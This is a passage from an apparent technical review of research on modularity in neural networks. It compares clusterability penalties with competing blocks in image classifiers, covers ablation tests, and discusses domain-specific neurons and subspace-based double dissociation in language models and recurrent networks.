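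In an intermediate case, where 79 percent of each class's images go to its main block and 7 percent go to each of the others, the mutual information is about 0.64, slightly less than half the maximum.

### ImageNet-100 and CIFAR-100

The main network has three convolutional stages followed by three hidden layers of 512 neurons. Rossigneux and Haroun trained it on ImageNet-100, a set of 100 ImageNet classes, and on CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes of small photographs. In the main comparison, they divided the second hidden layer into four blocks. The penalized and unpenalized networks do not select a block, so for them $Z$ is the block with the highest energy.

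| Dataset | Training | Accuracy | Mutual information |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-100 | No penalty | 58.8 ± 0.4% | 0.036 ± 0.006 |
| ImageNet-100 | Clusterability penalty | 57.7 ± 0.3% | 0.049 ± 0.012 |
| ImageNet-100 | Competition | 57.8 ± 0.6% | 0.649 ± 0.128 |
| CIFAR-100 | No penalty | 47.8 ± 2.1% | 0.114 ± 0.049 |
| CIFAR-100 | Clusterability penalty | 49.0 ± 1.1% | 0.139 ± 0.037 |
| CIFAR-100 | Competition | 48.9 ± 2.4% | 0.493 ± 0.194 |

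On ImageNet-100, competition raised the mutual information to 18 times that of the unpenalized network and 13 times that of the penalized one. On CIFAR-100, the factors were about 4 and 3.5. The penalty alone made no clear difference on either dataset. If every class favored one block equally strongly, as in the example above, that block would receive 79 percent of the class's ImageNet-100 images under competition, 39 percent with the penalty alone and 37 percent with neither. Chance is 25 percent.

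The methods differ little in accuracy. The penalty lowered accuracy by about one point on ImageNet-100 and not at all on CIFAR-100, although Rossigneux and Haroun write that it damages accuracy. Two random selections of 100 ImageNet classes gave similar results, with mutual information of 0.51 and 0.58 under competition and about 0.06 with the penalty.

The blocks of the competing networks in this table also lie around a ring with soft, overlapping boundaries, and each block can widen only if others narrow. Without this refinement, using plain equal blocks, the mutual information on ImageNet-100 was 0.41, still more than eight times the value for the penalized networks.

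Rossigneux and Haroun also varied the number of blocks and added a learned router, trained with standard terms for balanced use. Each cell gives mutual information, then accuracy:

| Blocks | Maximum information | Clusterability penalty | Competition | Learned router |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1.386 | 0.048; 57.9% | 0.638; 57.9% | 0.50; 57.6% |
| 8 | 2.079 | 0.062; 58.7% | 0.891; 57.8% | 0.78; 55.5% |
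| 16 | 2.773 | 0.113; 57.6% | 1.297; 56.8% | 0.90; 51.0% |

The router was as accurate as competition with four blocks but almost six percentage points less accurate with sixteen. Under competition, the information rose with the number of blocks mainly because its maximum possible value rose. It stayed between 43 and 47 percent of that maximum, so the inputs were divided more finely but not more strictly.

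Competition worked best in later layers. In single runs, mutual information was 0.41 when the blocks were in the first hidden layer, 0.50 in the second and 0.66 in the third. Only the network with first-layer blocks was less accurate than its matching unpenalized network (57.2 against 58.8 percent). This fits the pattern Shi and colleagues found, with shared early layers and specialized late ones.

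The effect carried over to larger architectures. Rossigneux and Haroun compare all three methods on one of these, a ResNet-18, only in an earlier draft. Mutual information was 0.55 with competition and between 0.04 and 0.06 with the other two methods, and all three accuracies were within about a point of each other.

### What the blocks have in common

Classes that share a block are often related. Rossigneux and Haroun assigned each class to the block it chose most often, then compared these groups with broad ImageNet categories, such as dogs or vehicles, which they had not used in training. Classes from the same category shared a block about three times as often as they would by chance. If that figure refers to four equal blocks, two random classes would share one about 24 percent of the time, and two from the same category roughly 73 percent.

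The groupings also partly recur between networks trained separately. Of the pairs of classes that shared a block in a four-block network, 28 percent also shared one in an eight-block network, compared with 14 percent for shuffled assignments. Splitting every block in half would have preserved about 48 percent. From eight blocks to sixteen, the figure was 27 percent, compared with 6 percent for shuffled assignments and about 46 percent for splitting in half. Arbitrary groupings would not be expected to recur in a new network, so this is better evidence of meaningful groups than the mutual information is.

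With the clusterability penalty, the corresponding figures were 22 and 11 percent, compared with 24 and 10 percent for shuffled assignments. The classes that most activated a given penalized block seem to have depended largely on the training run.

### Preferring a class without being able to handle it

In one control, Rossigneux and Haroun kept the entropy terms but left all blocks active during training. The blocks still became associated with particular classes, but accuracy fell when only the highest-energy block was used for each image, because the blocks had come to depend on one another. A block associated with dogs can therefore still fail the ON test on dogs.

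When blocks were trained to work alone, leaving every block on lowered accuracy from 58.1 to 53.5 percent in a network with one divided layer, and from 59.4 to 36.2 percent in a network with two. The later layers had only received one block's output at a time during training. So a block's ability to work alone seems to come from training it alone, and preferring a class isn't enough.

### How much of the association is built in

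The comparison favors competition from the start, because its loss directly rewards a choice that depends on the image. The average entropy per image subtracted from the entropy of average use is, by definition, the mutual information between the image $X$ and the block. Minimizing the added loss therefore maximizes $I(X;Z)$. The class is a property of the image, so this quantity splits into two parts:

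$$I(X;Z)=I(C;Z)+I(X;Z\mid C).$$

The loss rewards the sum, so a network that assigned dark images to one block and bright ones to another would satisfy it as well as one that separated dogs from trucks. A link between blocks and classes therefore isn't guaranteed, but it is likely because images of the same class tend to produce similar activity in late layers. The classification loss may strengthen this link, since a block that receives fewer classes has fewer distinctions to learn.

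Ji, Vedaldi and Henriques (2018), in *Invariant Information Clustering for Unsupervised Image Classification and Segmentation*, used similar pressures to train a network without any labels. They trained it to put each image and an altered copy of it in the same cluster, to assign images confidently, and to use the clusters evenly. On CIFAR-10, the clusters matched the true classes for 61.7 percent of images. The altered copies helped by discouraging clusters based on incidental details, and Rossigneux and Haroun use no equivalent.

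Since the four blocks are used almost equally, the choice of block carries about 1.38 units of information about the image. Only 0.64 of these concern the class. The other 54 percent distinguish images with the same label, perhaps by pose or background. The paper doesn't examine whether that part is specialization by input type or arbitrary.

The measure is also hard to apply to a network that wasn't trained to select between blocks. Suppose block A's energy is always between 10 and 12, while block B's is 8 for dogs and 2 for everything else. A wins every time, so the mutual information is zero, even though B responds very selectively. Dividing each block's energy by its own average before comparing them would help. *Autonomy-of-Experts Models* gives a related reason for caution, reporting that in ordinary language models no single place to measure an expert's activity was always the best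 guide to what the expert could do.

Like other tests by label, mutual information can also miss a division by subtask.

### Removing the blocks

High mutual information doesn't show that a block is necessary. A router could reach the maximum by sending each class to one of four identical blocks, even though any of them could process that class equally well. Selecting by energy requires the blocks to differ in how strongly they respond, but not in what they can do. *Data Scarcity and Model Sparsity* (2026) makes this point about experts in language models, which can receive entirely different text and still learn similar functions. It instead measures specialization by how much the loss rises when an expert is removed. *How Modular Is a Frontier Mixture-of-Experts?* (2026) reports that apparent modularity in a large language model mostly disappeared under a causal test.

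Rossigneux and Haroun ran such a removal test on one network of each kind. Each network had four blocks in the second and third hidden layers. They assigned every class to its favorite block, removed one block at a time, and compared the accuracy lost on that block's classes with the accuracy lost on all other classes. The losses and gaps are in percentage points.

| Layer | Training | Loss on own classes | Loss on other classes | Gap | Gaps of single blocks | Most classes in one block |
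|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Second | No penalty | 32.2 | 21.6 | 10.6 | 7 to 14 | 39 |
| Second | Clusterability penalty | 37.4 | 15.5 | 21.9 | 14 to 55 | 69 |
| Second | Competition | 22.4 | 11.4 | 11.0 | 6 to 15 | 28 |
| Third | No penalty | 19.9 | 13.1 | 6.8 | 5 to 9 | 45 |
| Third | Clusterability penalty | 24.5 | 10.6 | 13.9 | 16 to 38 | 86 |
| Third | Competition | 27.3 | 9.2 | 18.2 | 12 to 29 | 28 |

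The networks rank differently by gap than by mutual information. In the second layer, where competition raised mutual information so much, the network with competition has almost the same gap as the unpenalized network, while the penalized network's gap is twice as large. In both layers, every penalized block has a larger gap than any unpenalized block. The penalty may therefore make blocks more necessary for particular classes, an effect that didn't appear in the 2025 tests on CIFAR-10.

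(In the third layer, the penalized network's overall gap is smaller than the gap of any of its blocks. This happens because one block with a mild effect supplies most of the losses on "own" classes, while the other three supply most of the losses on "other" classes.)

Rossigneux and Haroun give more weight to how unevenly the classes are divided among blocks in the penalized network, where one third-layer block is the favorite of 86 classes and the others share 14. This unevenness makes the gaps harder to interpret, because a block that is generally less active becomes the favorite only of classes that activate it unusually strongly, and removing it should hurt those classes most. The second-layer block with the gap of 55 points is the favorite of only three classes. But the blocks with 69 and 86 classes also have larger gaps than any unpenalized block, so small groups of extreme classes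 can't explain the whole difference.

Uneven ownership doesn't mean most blocks are idle, either. If the four blocks had the highest energy on 38, 24, 20 and 18 percent of images in every class, the first would own all 100 classes, although the other three together had the highest energy on 62 percent of images. Under competition, even ownership results partly from the loss, which rewards even use.

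The competing network's losses are also puzzling. If only the chosen block acts on an image, removing a different block should change nothing. In the simple model with 79 percent preferences, each class sends about 7 percent of its images to any one of its less favored blocks, so removing that block could cost the class at most 7 points. The average loss in the second layer was 11 points. Perhaps the preferences were more mixed, the soft boundaries made blocks share neurons, or the test left all the other blocks on. Rossigneux and Haroun don't specify which blocks were active, which limits how well these losses can be compared with those of the other networks.

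The larger gaps under the penalty come from only one training run of each kind, so they justify further testing but don't overturn the 2025 result. Part of each gap could also come from a constant push towards certain labels, as in the truck example from the 2024 classifiers. Repeating the test over several runs, with each removed block replaced by its average activity, would address both problems.

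### What a weight penalty leaves out

With the clusterability penalty, every block still processes and learns from every image. Competition changes which images each block learns from, without constraining the weights. The difference in class preference is therefore unsurprising, and it suggests that the image labels could be divided among blocks.

The experiments don't show whether separating the weights helps once blocks compete, because Rossigneux and Haroun didn't combine competition with the clusterability penalty and report no clusterability score for any of the networks. Training a network with both could show whether blocks with few connections between them divide the classes more sharply or become easier to remove without side effects.

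*SpecDrop* (Wang and Lei, 2026) also suggests that specialization depends on which images train each part. Its CIFAR-100 networks have 20 parallel branches with no connections between them. In one version, each branch counts more for images from one assigned category, such as fish or flowers. For 68.3 percent of the 20 categories, removing the assigned branch did the most damage. Unlike competition, this method needs the image's category even after training.

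When all branches counted equally, the figure was 3.3 percent, close to the 5 percent expected by chance. That figure alone doesn't rule out specialization. The network had no information about which branch the researchers had assigned to which category, so the branches could have specialized in a different order and still scored 5 percent. But Wang and Lei also mapped the damage for every pair of branch and category and found no specialization in the equally weighted branches, even though these were completely separate.

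## 2026: specialization in networks trained without a penalty

Golechha and colleagues found in 2025 that penalized clusters were no more specialized than parts of ordinary networks. The clusters could therefore be quite specialized only if ordinary networks already are, in which case the penalty would not be the cause. Ordinary networks usually specialize to some degree. In Rossigneux and Haroun's removal test, for example, even the unpenalized blocks mattered more for their favorite classes than for others.

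The 2021 and 2022 tests found little division by label in ordinary image classifiers. Studies from 2026 found more division in language models and recurrent networks, but they tested for kinds other than division by label.

### Neurons for language and for reasoning

*Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models* (Han, Andreas and colleagues, 2026) studied six language models with 24 to 123 billion parameters, using 46 tasks from four domains: language (8 tasks), formal reasoning (20 tasks in arithmetic, logic and code), physical reasoning (9) and social reasoning (9). Neuroscientists associate each domain with a different network of human brain regions.

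Each task consists of pairs of nearly identical prompts with different correct answers, such as "The keys on the table", which continues with "are", and "The key on the table", which continues with "is". Han and colleagues gave every MLP neuron $i$ the score

$$(z_i^{\text{original}}-z_i^{\text{alternative}})\,\frac{\partial m}{\partial z_i},$$

where $z_i$ is the neuron's activity and $m$ is how strongly the model prefers the original answer. A neuron scores high if it responds differently to the two prompts and this difference affects the answer. For each task they kept the top 0.1 percent, which is 1,311 to 2,523 neurons depending on the model.

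They measured the overlap between two tasks as the number of neurons in both sets divided by the number in either. It averaged 12.9 percent within a domain and 3.0 percent between domains. If the sets are equal in size, two tasks share about 23 percent of their top neurons within a domain and 6 percent across domains, while random sets would share 0.1 percent. The domains are therefore far from fully separate, and even two tasks from the same domain rely mostly on different neurons.

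The removal test ran the model on one task while giving the top neurons from another task the activity they would have had on the alternative prompt. The losses are in percentage points of accuracy.

| Domain the neurons came from | Loss on other tasks in that domain | Loss on tasks in other domains |
|---|---|---|
| Language | 20.4 | 0.5 |
| Formal reasoning | 32.0 | 3.0 |
| Physical reasoning | 16.0 | 4.1 |
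| Social reasoning | 7.9 | 2.0 |

Language has the clearest double dissociation. Disabling its neurons lowered scores in the other domains by less than half a point, and disabling the other domains' neurons lowered language scores by about 0.4 points. For social reasoning, the difference was not statistically significant.

The losses within domains would probably be smaller if the tasks were more varied. Three of the eight language tasks test whether words like "this" and "those" match the following noun, and many of the arithmetic tasks are the same kind of sum in digits and in words. Such tasks would share neurons even if the model had no broader division for language or formal reasoning. The replacement activity also pushes the model toward the wrong answer. When Han and colleagues used average activity instead in one of the models, the loss on other language tasks from replacing language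 neurons' activity fell from 19.6 to 6.2 points, which was still ten times the loss in other domains.

They also ran the overlap analysis on GPT-2 small, which can do the language tasks but almost none of the reasoning tasks. Tasks from the same domain shared 2.7 times as many neurons, by the overlap measure, as tasks from different domains, but the ratio fell to 1.6 without the language tasks. This suggests that shared vocabulary alone doesn't produce the pattern in the larger models. The result also makes GPT-2 small, on which Golechha and colleagues counted failing modules, an unpromising place to look for reasoning clusters.

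The specialized neurons are a tiny part of each model, whereas a clusterability penalty divides whole layers into clusters. In one 32-billion-parameter model, Han and colleagues widened the selection from 0.1 to 5 percent of neurons. The loss within domains rose from 18.3 to 43.0 points, but the loss in other domains also rose, from 2.0 to 16.6. A cluster containing a quarter of a layer would hold a share of neurons five times as large. A model can therefore have highly specialized neurons even if no quarter of a layer is specialized. Han and colleagues also chose neurons by their effects, not their connections, so an algorithm that minimizes n-cut might not group them together.

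Results from MLP neurons may not hold for attention neurons. *RACE* (2026) selected important neurons for mathematics, code and general text. The three sets shared about 26 percent of their attention neurons but only 8.5 percent of their MLP neurons.

### Languages separate more cleanly than school subjects

In *Decodable but Not Detachable*, Armstrong, Ayoobi and Mukherjee (2026) applied one method to both school subjects (quantitative subjects, biomedicine, humanities and social sciences, and elementary science) and languages (English, Spanish, Chinese and computer code). They tested three models with 1.5 to 7 billion parameters each and 939,008 MLP neurons in total.

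If $M_{d,n}$ is the average size of neuron $n$'s activity on domain $d$, the neuron's share for that domain is

$$\sigma_{d,n}=\frac{M_{d,n}}{\sum_{d'}M_{d',n}}.$$

With four domains, a neuron equally active on all of them has a share of 0.25 for each. For each domain, Armstrong and colleagues zeroed the 2 percent of neurons with the highest shares, after excluding a few that were extremely active on everything. They then subtracted the damage caused by zeroing the same number of random neurons. The ranges below cover the three models.

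| Measure | Subjects | Languages and code |
|---|---|---|
| Neurons with a share above 0.6 | None | 0.65–1.14% |
| Average damage to the neurons' own domain | 0.121–0.181 in accuracy | 1.82–3.37 nats |
| Average damage to other domains | 0.031–0.076 in accuracy | −0.060 to 0.006 nats |
| Largest overlap between two sets | 1.6% | 0.3% |

The loss, in nats, measures how badly the model predicts the next piece of text. An increase of 3.37 nats means the probability it gives to the correct continuation typically falls by a factor of 29. Zeroing the Chinese neurons in the largest model raised the loss by 8.58 nats on Chinese and 0.013 on English.

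If Armstrong and colleagues report accuracy on a scale from 0 to 1, removing a subject's neurons lowers accuracy on that subject by 12 to 18 points and on other subjects by 3 to 8. This shows some selectivity, though much less than for languages, and the paper describes the damage for subjects as flat. A simple classifier could identify the subject from the model's activity more than 85 percent of the time, so a model can contain information about a subject without having neurons whose removal affects only that subject.

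The low overlap in the last row is weak evidence of specialization because the way the neurons were selected nearly guarantees it. A neuron's four shares add up to 1, so a neuron with an unusually high share for one domain is unlikely to have one for another. Random sets of this size would overlap by about 1 percent, and most pairs of subjects overlapped by less. Clusters created by a penalty don't overlap at all, but this isn't evidence of what they do.

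Armstrong and colleagues propose that removable sets form only where the training data were already separate at the level of words and symbols. Chinese text and computer code look very different from English prose, so they would train different neurons, whereas biology and physics questions share most of their English. This fits the experiments with competing blocks, in which specialization depended on which images each block learned from. But Armstrong and colleagues inferred this cause without testing it by training models on differently separated data.

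"Only" also seems too strong, because Han and colleagues found a partial separation between physical and social reasoning even though both sets of tasks are in English. Their models were larger, and they selected neurons by their effect on the answer. Averaging activity over a whole question could miss neurons that matter only when the model chooses its answer, and Armstrong and colleagues acknowledge that other selection methods might find different neurons.

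Their "code" neurons also contributed to solving mathematics problems. Zeroing them lowered accuracy on grade-school problems, written in English, by 16 to 24 points more than zeroing random neurons did. Han and colleagues similarly found that arithmetic and code tasks shared neurons.

In models trained without a penalty, languages and code had neurons that could be cleanly removed, but even whole subjects did not. This strengthens the case for testing penalized clusters on broader divisions than the groups of chemistry questions used in 2025.

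### Constant signals and shared connections

Zeroing the Chinese neurons may have partly removed a constant effect, as with the truck cluster in the invented example for the 2024 classifiers. If those neurons simply raise the score of every Chinese character, removing them would damage predictions on all Chinese text. Armstrong and colleagues found many of the Spanish and Chinese neurons in the final layers, where such an effect is plausible.

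*Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (Yavuz, 2026) found a similar case in a small language model that had to choose the correct capital city from two options. Zeroing 12 selected neurons reduced the model's preference for the correct answer by 27 percent, while zeroing random neurons had almost no effect. But replacing the 12 neurons' activity with their activity on other capital questions also had almost no effect. The neurons supplied a nearly constant signal that the model needed for every question. The test Han and colleagues used is less vulnerable to this problem because it changes only the activity that differs between two versions of a prompt.

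Kisako, Kuribayashi and Sasano (2026), in *Are Linguistic and Arithmetic Circuits Dissociated in LLMs?*, tested the connections between attention heads and MLPs, rather than testing neurons. For each task, they kept the 2.5 percent of connections that mattered most and fed the rest activity from an altered prompt with a different answer. This is similar to the ON test. They then checked how well each task's connections supported the other tasks.

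In two of the five models tested, the ones reported in most detail, calculating "2 * 1 + 3" and calculating "two times one plus three" relied on similar connections. Writing out the same expression in words, without calculating it, relied on different ones. The models therefore seem to divide this work by subtask more than by the form of the input. Connections used for grammar contributed little to arithmetic, and vice versa.

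*Are formal and functional linguistic mechanisms dissociated in language models?* (2025) found little overlap even among the circuits for different language tasks, which suggests that language isn't a single module. Kisako and colleagues also warn that circuits with few connections in common may still depend on each other, if those few have a large effect. Penalized clusters may likewise depend on each other through the weights that remain between them.

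### Divisions that groups of neurons miss

All the tests of clusters so far remove whole neurons. A simple network shows what they can miss. Suppose it has inputs $a$ and $b$, must output both, and has two hidden neurons that can take negative values:

$$h_1=a+b,\qquad h_2=a-b,$$

$$y_a=\frac{h_1+h_2}{2},\qquad y_b=\frac{h_1-h_2}{2}.$$

Removing either neuron makes both outputs wrong. But setting $h_1+h_2$ to zero while keeping $h_1-h_2$ makes only $y_a$ wrong. The network divides its work perfectly, but along directions that mix its neurons. All four input weights have size 1, so with one input and one neuron in each cluster, the clusterability score $C$ is 0.5, the chance value. A network with $h_1=a$ and $h_2=b$ would divide the work in the same way and have $C=1$.

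In October 2026, Saha and colleagues tested for such divisions in trained networks. They multiply a layer's activity $h$ by a matrix $Q$ and split the result into three parts:

$$Qh=[z_A,\;z_B,\;z_{\text{rest}}].$$

The first two parts are for tasks A and B, and the third contains everything else. The matrix can be one of three kinds. A permutation only sorts whole neurons into groups. An orthogonal matrix can also rotate the activity, so that each part is a combination of neurons. A general invertible matrix can also stretch and skew the activity, so the directions for the two tasks don't need to be at right angles.

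To test a division, they set one part to zero at every time step, convert the activity back with $Q^{-1}$ and let the network continue. Removing a task's own part should lower accuracy on that task. Let $s_A$ and $s_B$ be these intended losses for the two tasks, and $u_A$ and $u_B$ the unintended losses on each task when they remove the other task's part. The double dissociation index is

$$\text{DDI}=\max\big(0,\;\min(s_A,s_B)-\max(u_A,u_B)\big).$$

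It is positive only if the smaller intended loss exceeds the larger unintended one.

In one experiment, networks had to report either the motion or the color of a stimulus. On average over ten networks, removing the motion part lowered accuracy by 36.4 percentage points on motion and 3.6 on color. Removing the color part lowered it by 31.4 points on color and 2.6 on motion. These averages give an index of $0.314-0.036=0.278$. Guessing is right half the time and the complete networks were 87 percent accurate, so the index could hardly exceed 0.37, and the measured separation is about three quarters of that maximum. This result required a general linear map. Neither groups of neurons nor rotated combinations gave an index much above zero.

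The main comparison is between two recurrent networks of 256 neurons that learned 11 tasks. One network had softplus neurons, whose outputs are always positive, and the other had tanh neurons, whose outputs lie between −1 and 1. In one task, Anti, the network responds in the direction opposite to a stimulus. In another, DM1, it identifies which of two stimuli is stronger.

| How the activity is divided | DDI, softplus | DDI, tanh |
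|---|---|---|
| By neuron, according to which task changes its activity more | 0.59 | 0.00 |
| By neuron, best reassignment found | 0.59–0.73 | 0.08 |
| Rotated subspaces | 0.73 | 0.37 |
| Linear subspaces | 0.70 | 0.47 |

For the best reassignment in softplus networks, the table gives the range for all four methods. The subspaces show that the tanh network separates the two tasks, which testing only neurons would barely reveal.

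Dorrell and colleagues offer a possible reason for the difference. In their theory, neurons whose activity can't be negative may need a large constant added to it to represent two quantities at once, so using a separate neuron for each quantity can be more efficient. This restriction applies to softplus neurons but not to tanh neurons. Removing groups of softplus neurons can also reveal separate computations. In *Flexible multitask computation in recurrent networks utilizes shared dynamical motifs*, removing one such group harmed only the tasks that required a delayed response.

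The controls suggest that even a flexible matrix cannot separate everything. For pairs of tasks that share their main computation, the highest index was 0.05, even with the most favorable settings. In the motion and color networks, random matrices that stretched the activity equally gave an average index of 0.001, and matrices fitted to shuffled answers gave 0.01.

It is unclear how much the penalty experiments missed by testing only groups of neurons. The neurons in Golechha and colleagues' small classifiers replace negative sums with zero, which makes them more like softplus neurons than tanh neurons. But Saha and colleagues found that in a large image model, groups of neurons barely separated content from style, while linear subspaces separated them well. This evidence comes from comparing which images produce similar activity in each subspace, not from removing subspaces.

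A penalty could also move an existing division onto separate neurons without creating a new one, as in the change from $C=0.5$ to $C=1$ in the simple network. That would still help researchers who want to remove an ability by deleting a cluster. Researchers could test for this by calculating the double dissociation index for both clusters and linear subspaces, with and without the penalty. If the penalty raised only the index for clusters, it would have moved an existing division onto separate neurons.

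Saha and colleagues needed task labels to find their subspaces. For the recurrent networks, they fitted $Q$ so that each part could produce the correct answers for a known task. A clusterability penalty uses only the weights, so it may not find a good subspace or match its clusters to one, even if one exists. *Decomposing Representation Space into Interpretable Subspaces with Unsupervised Learning* (2025) finds subspaces without labels, using only the network's activity. Most of them are interpretable, though the division is still too coarse. But a clusterability penalty doesn't use activity either.
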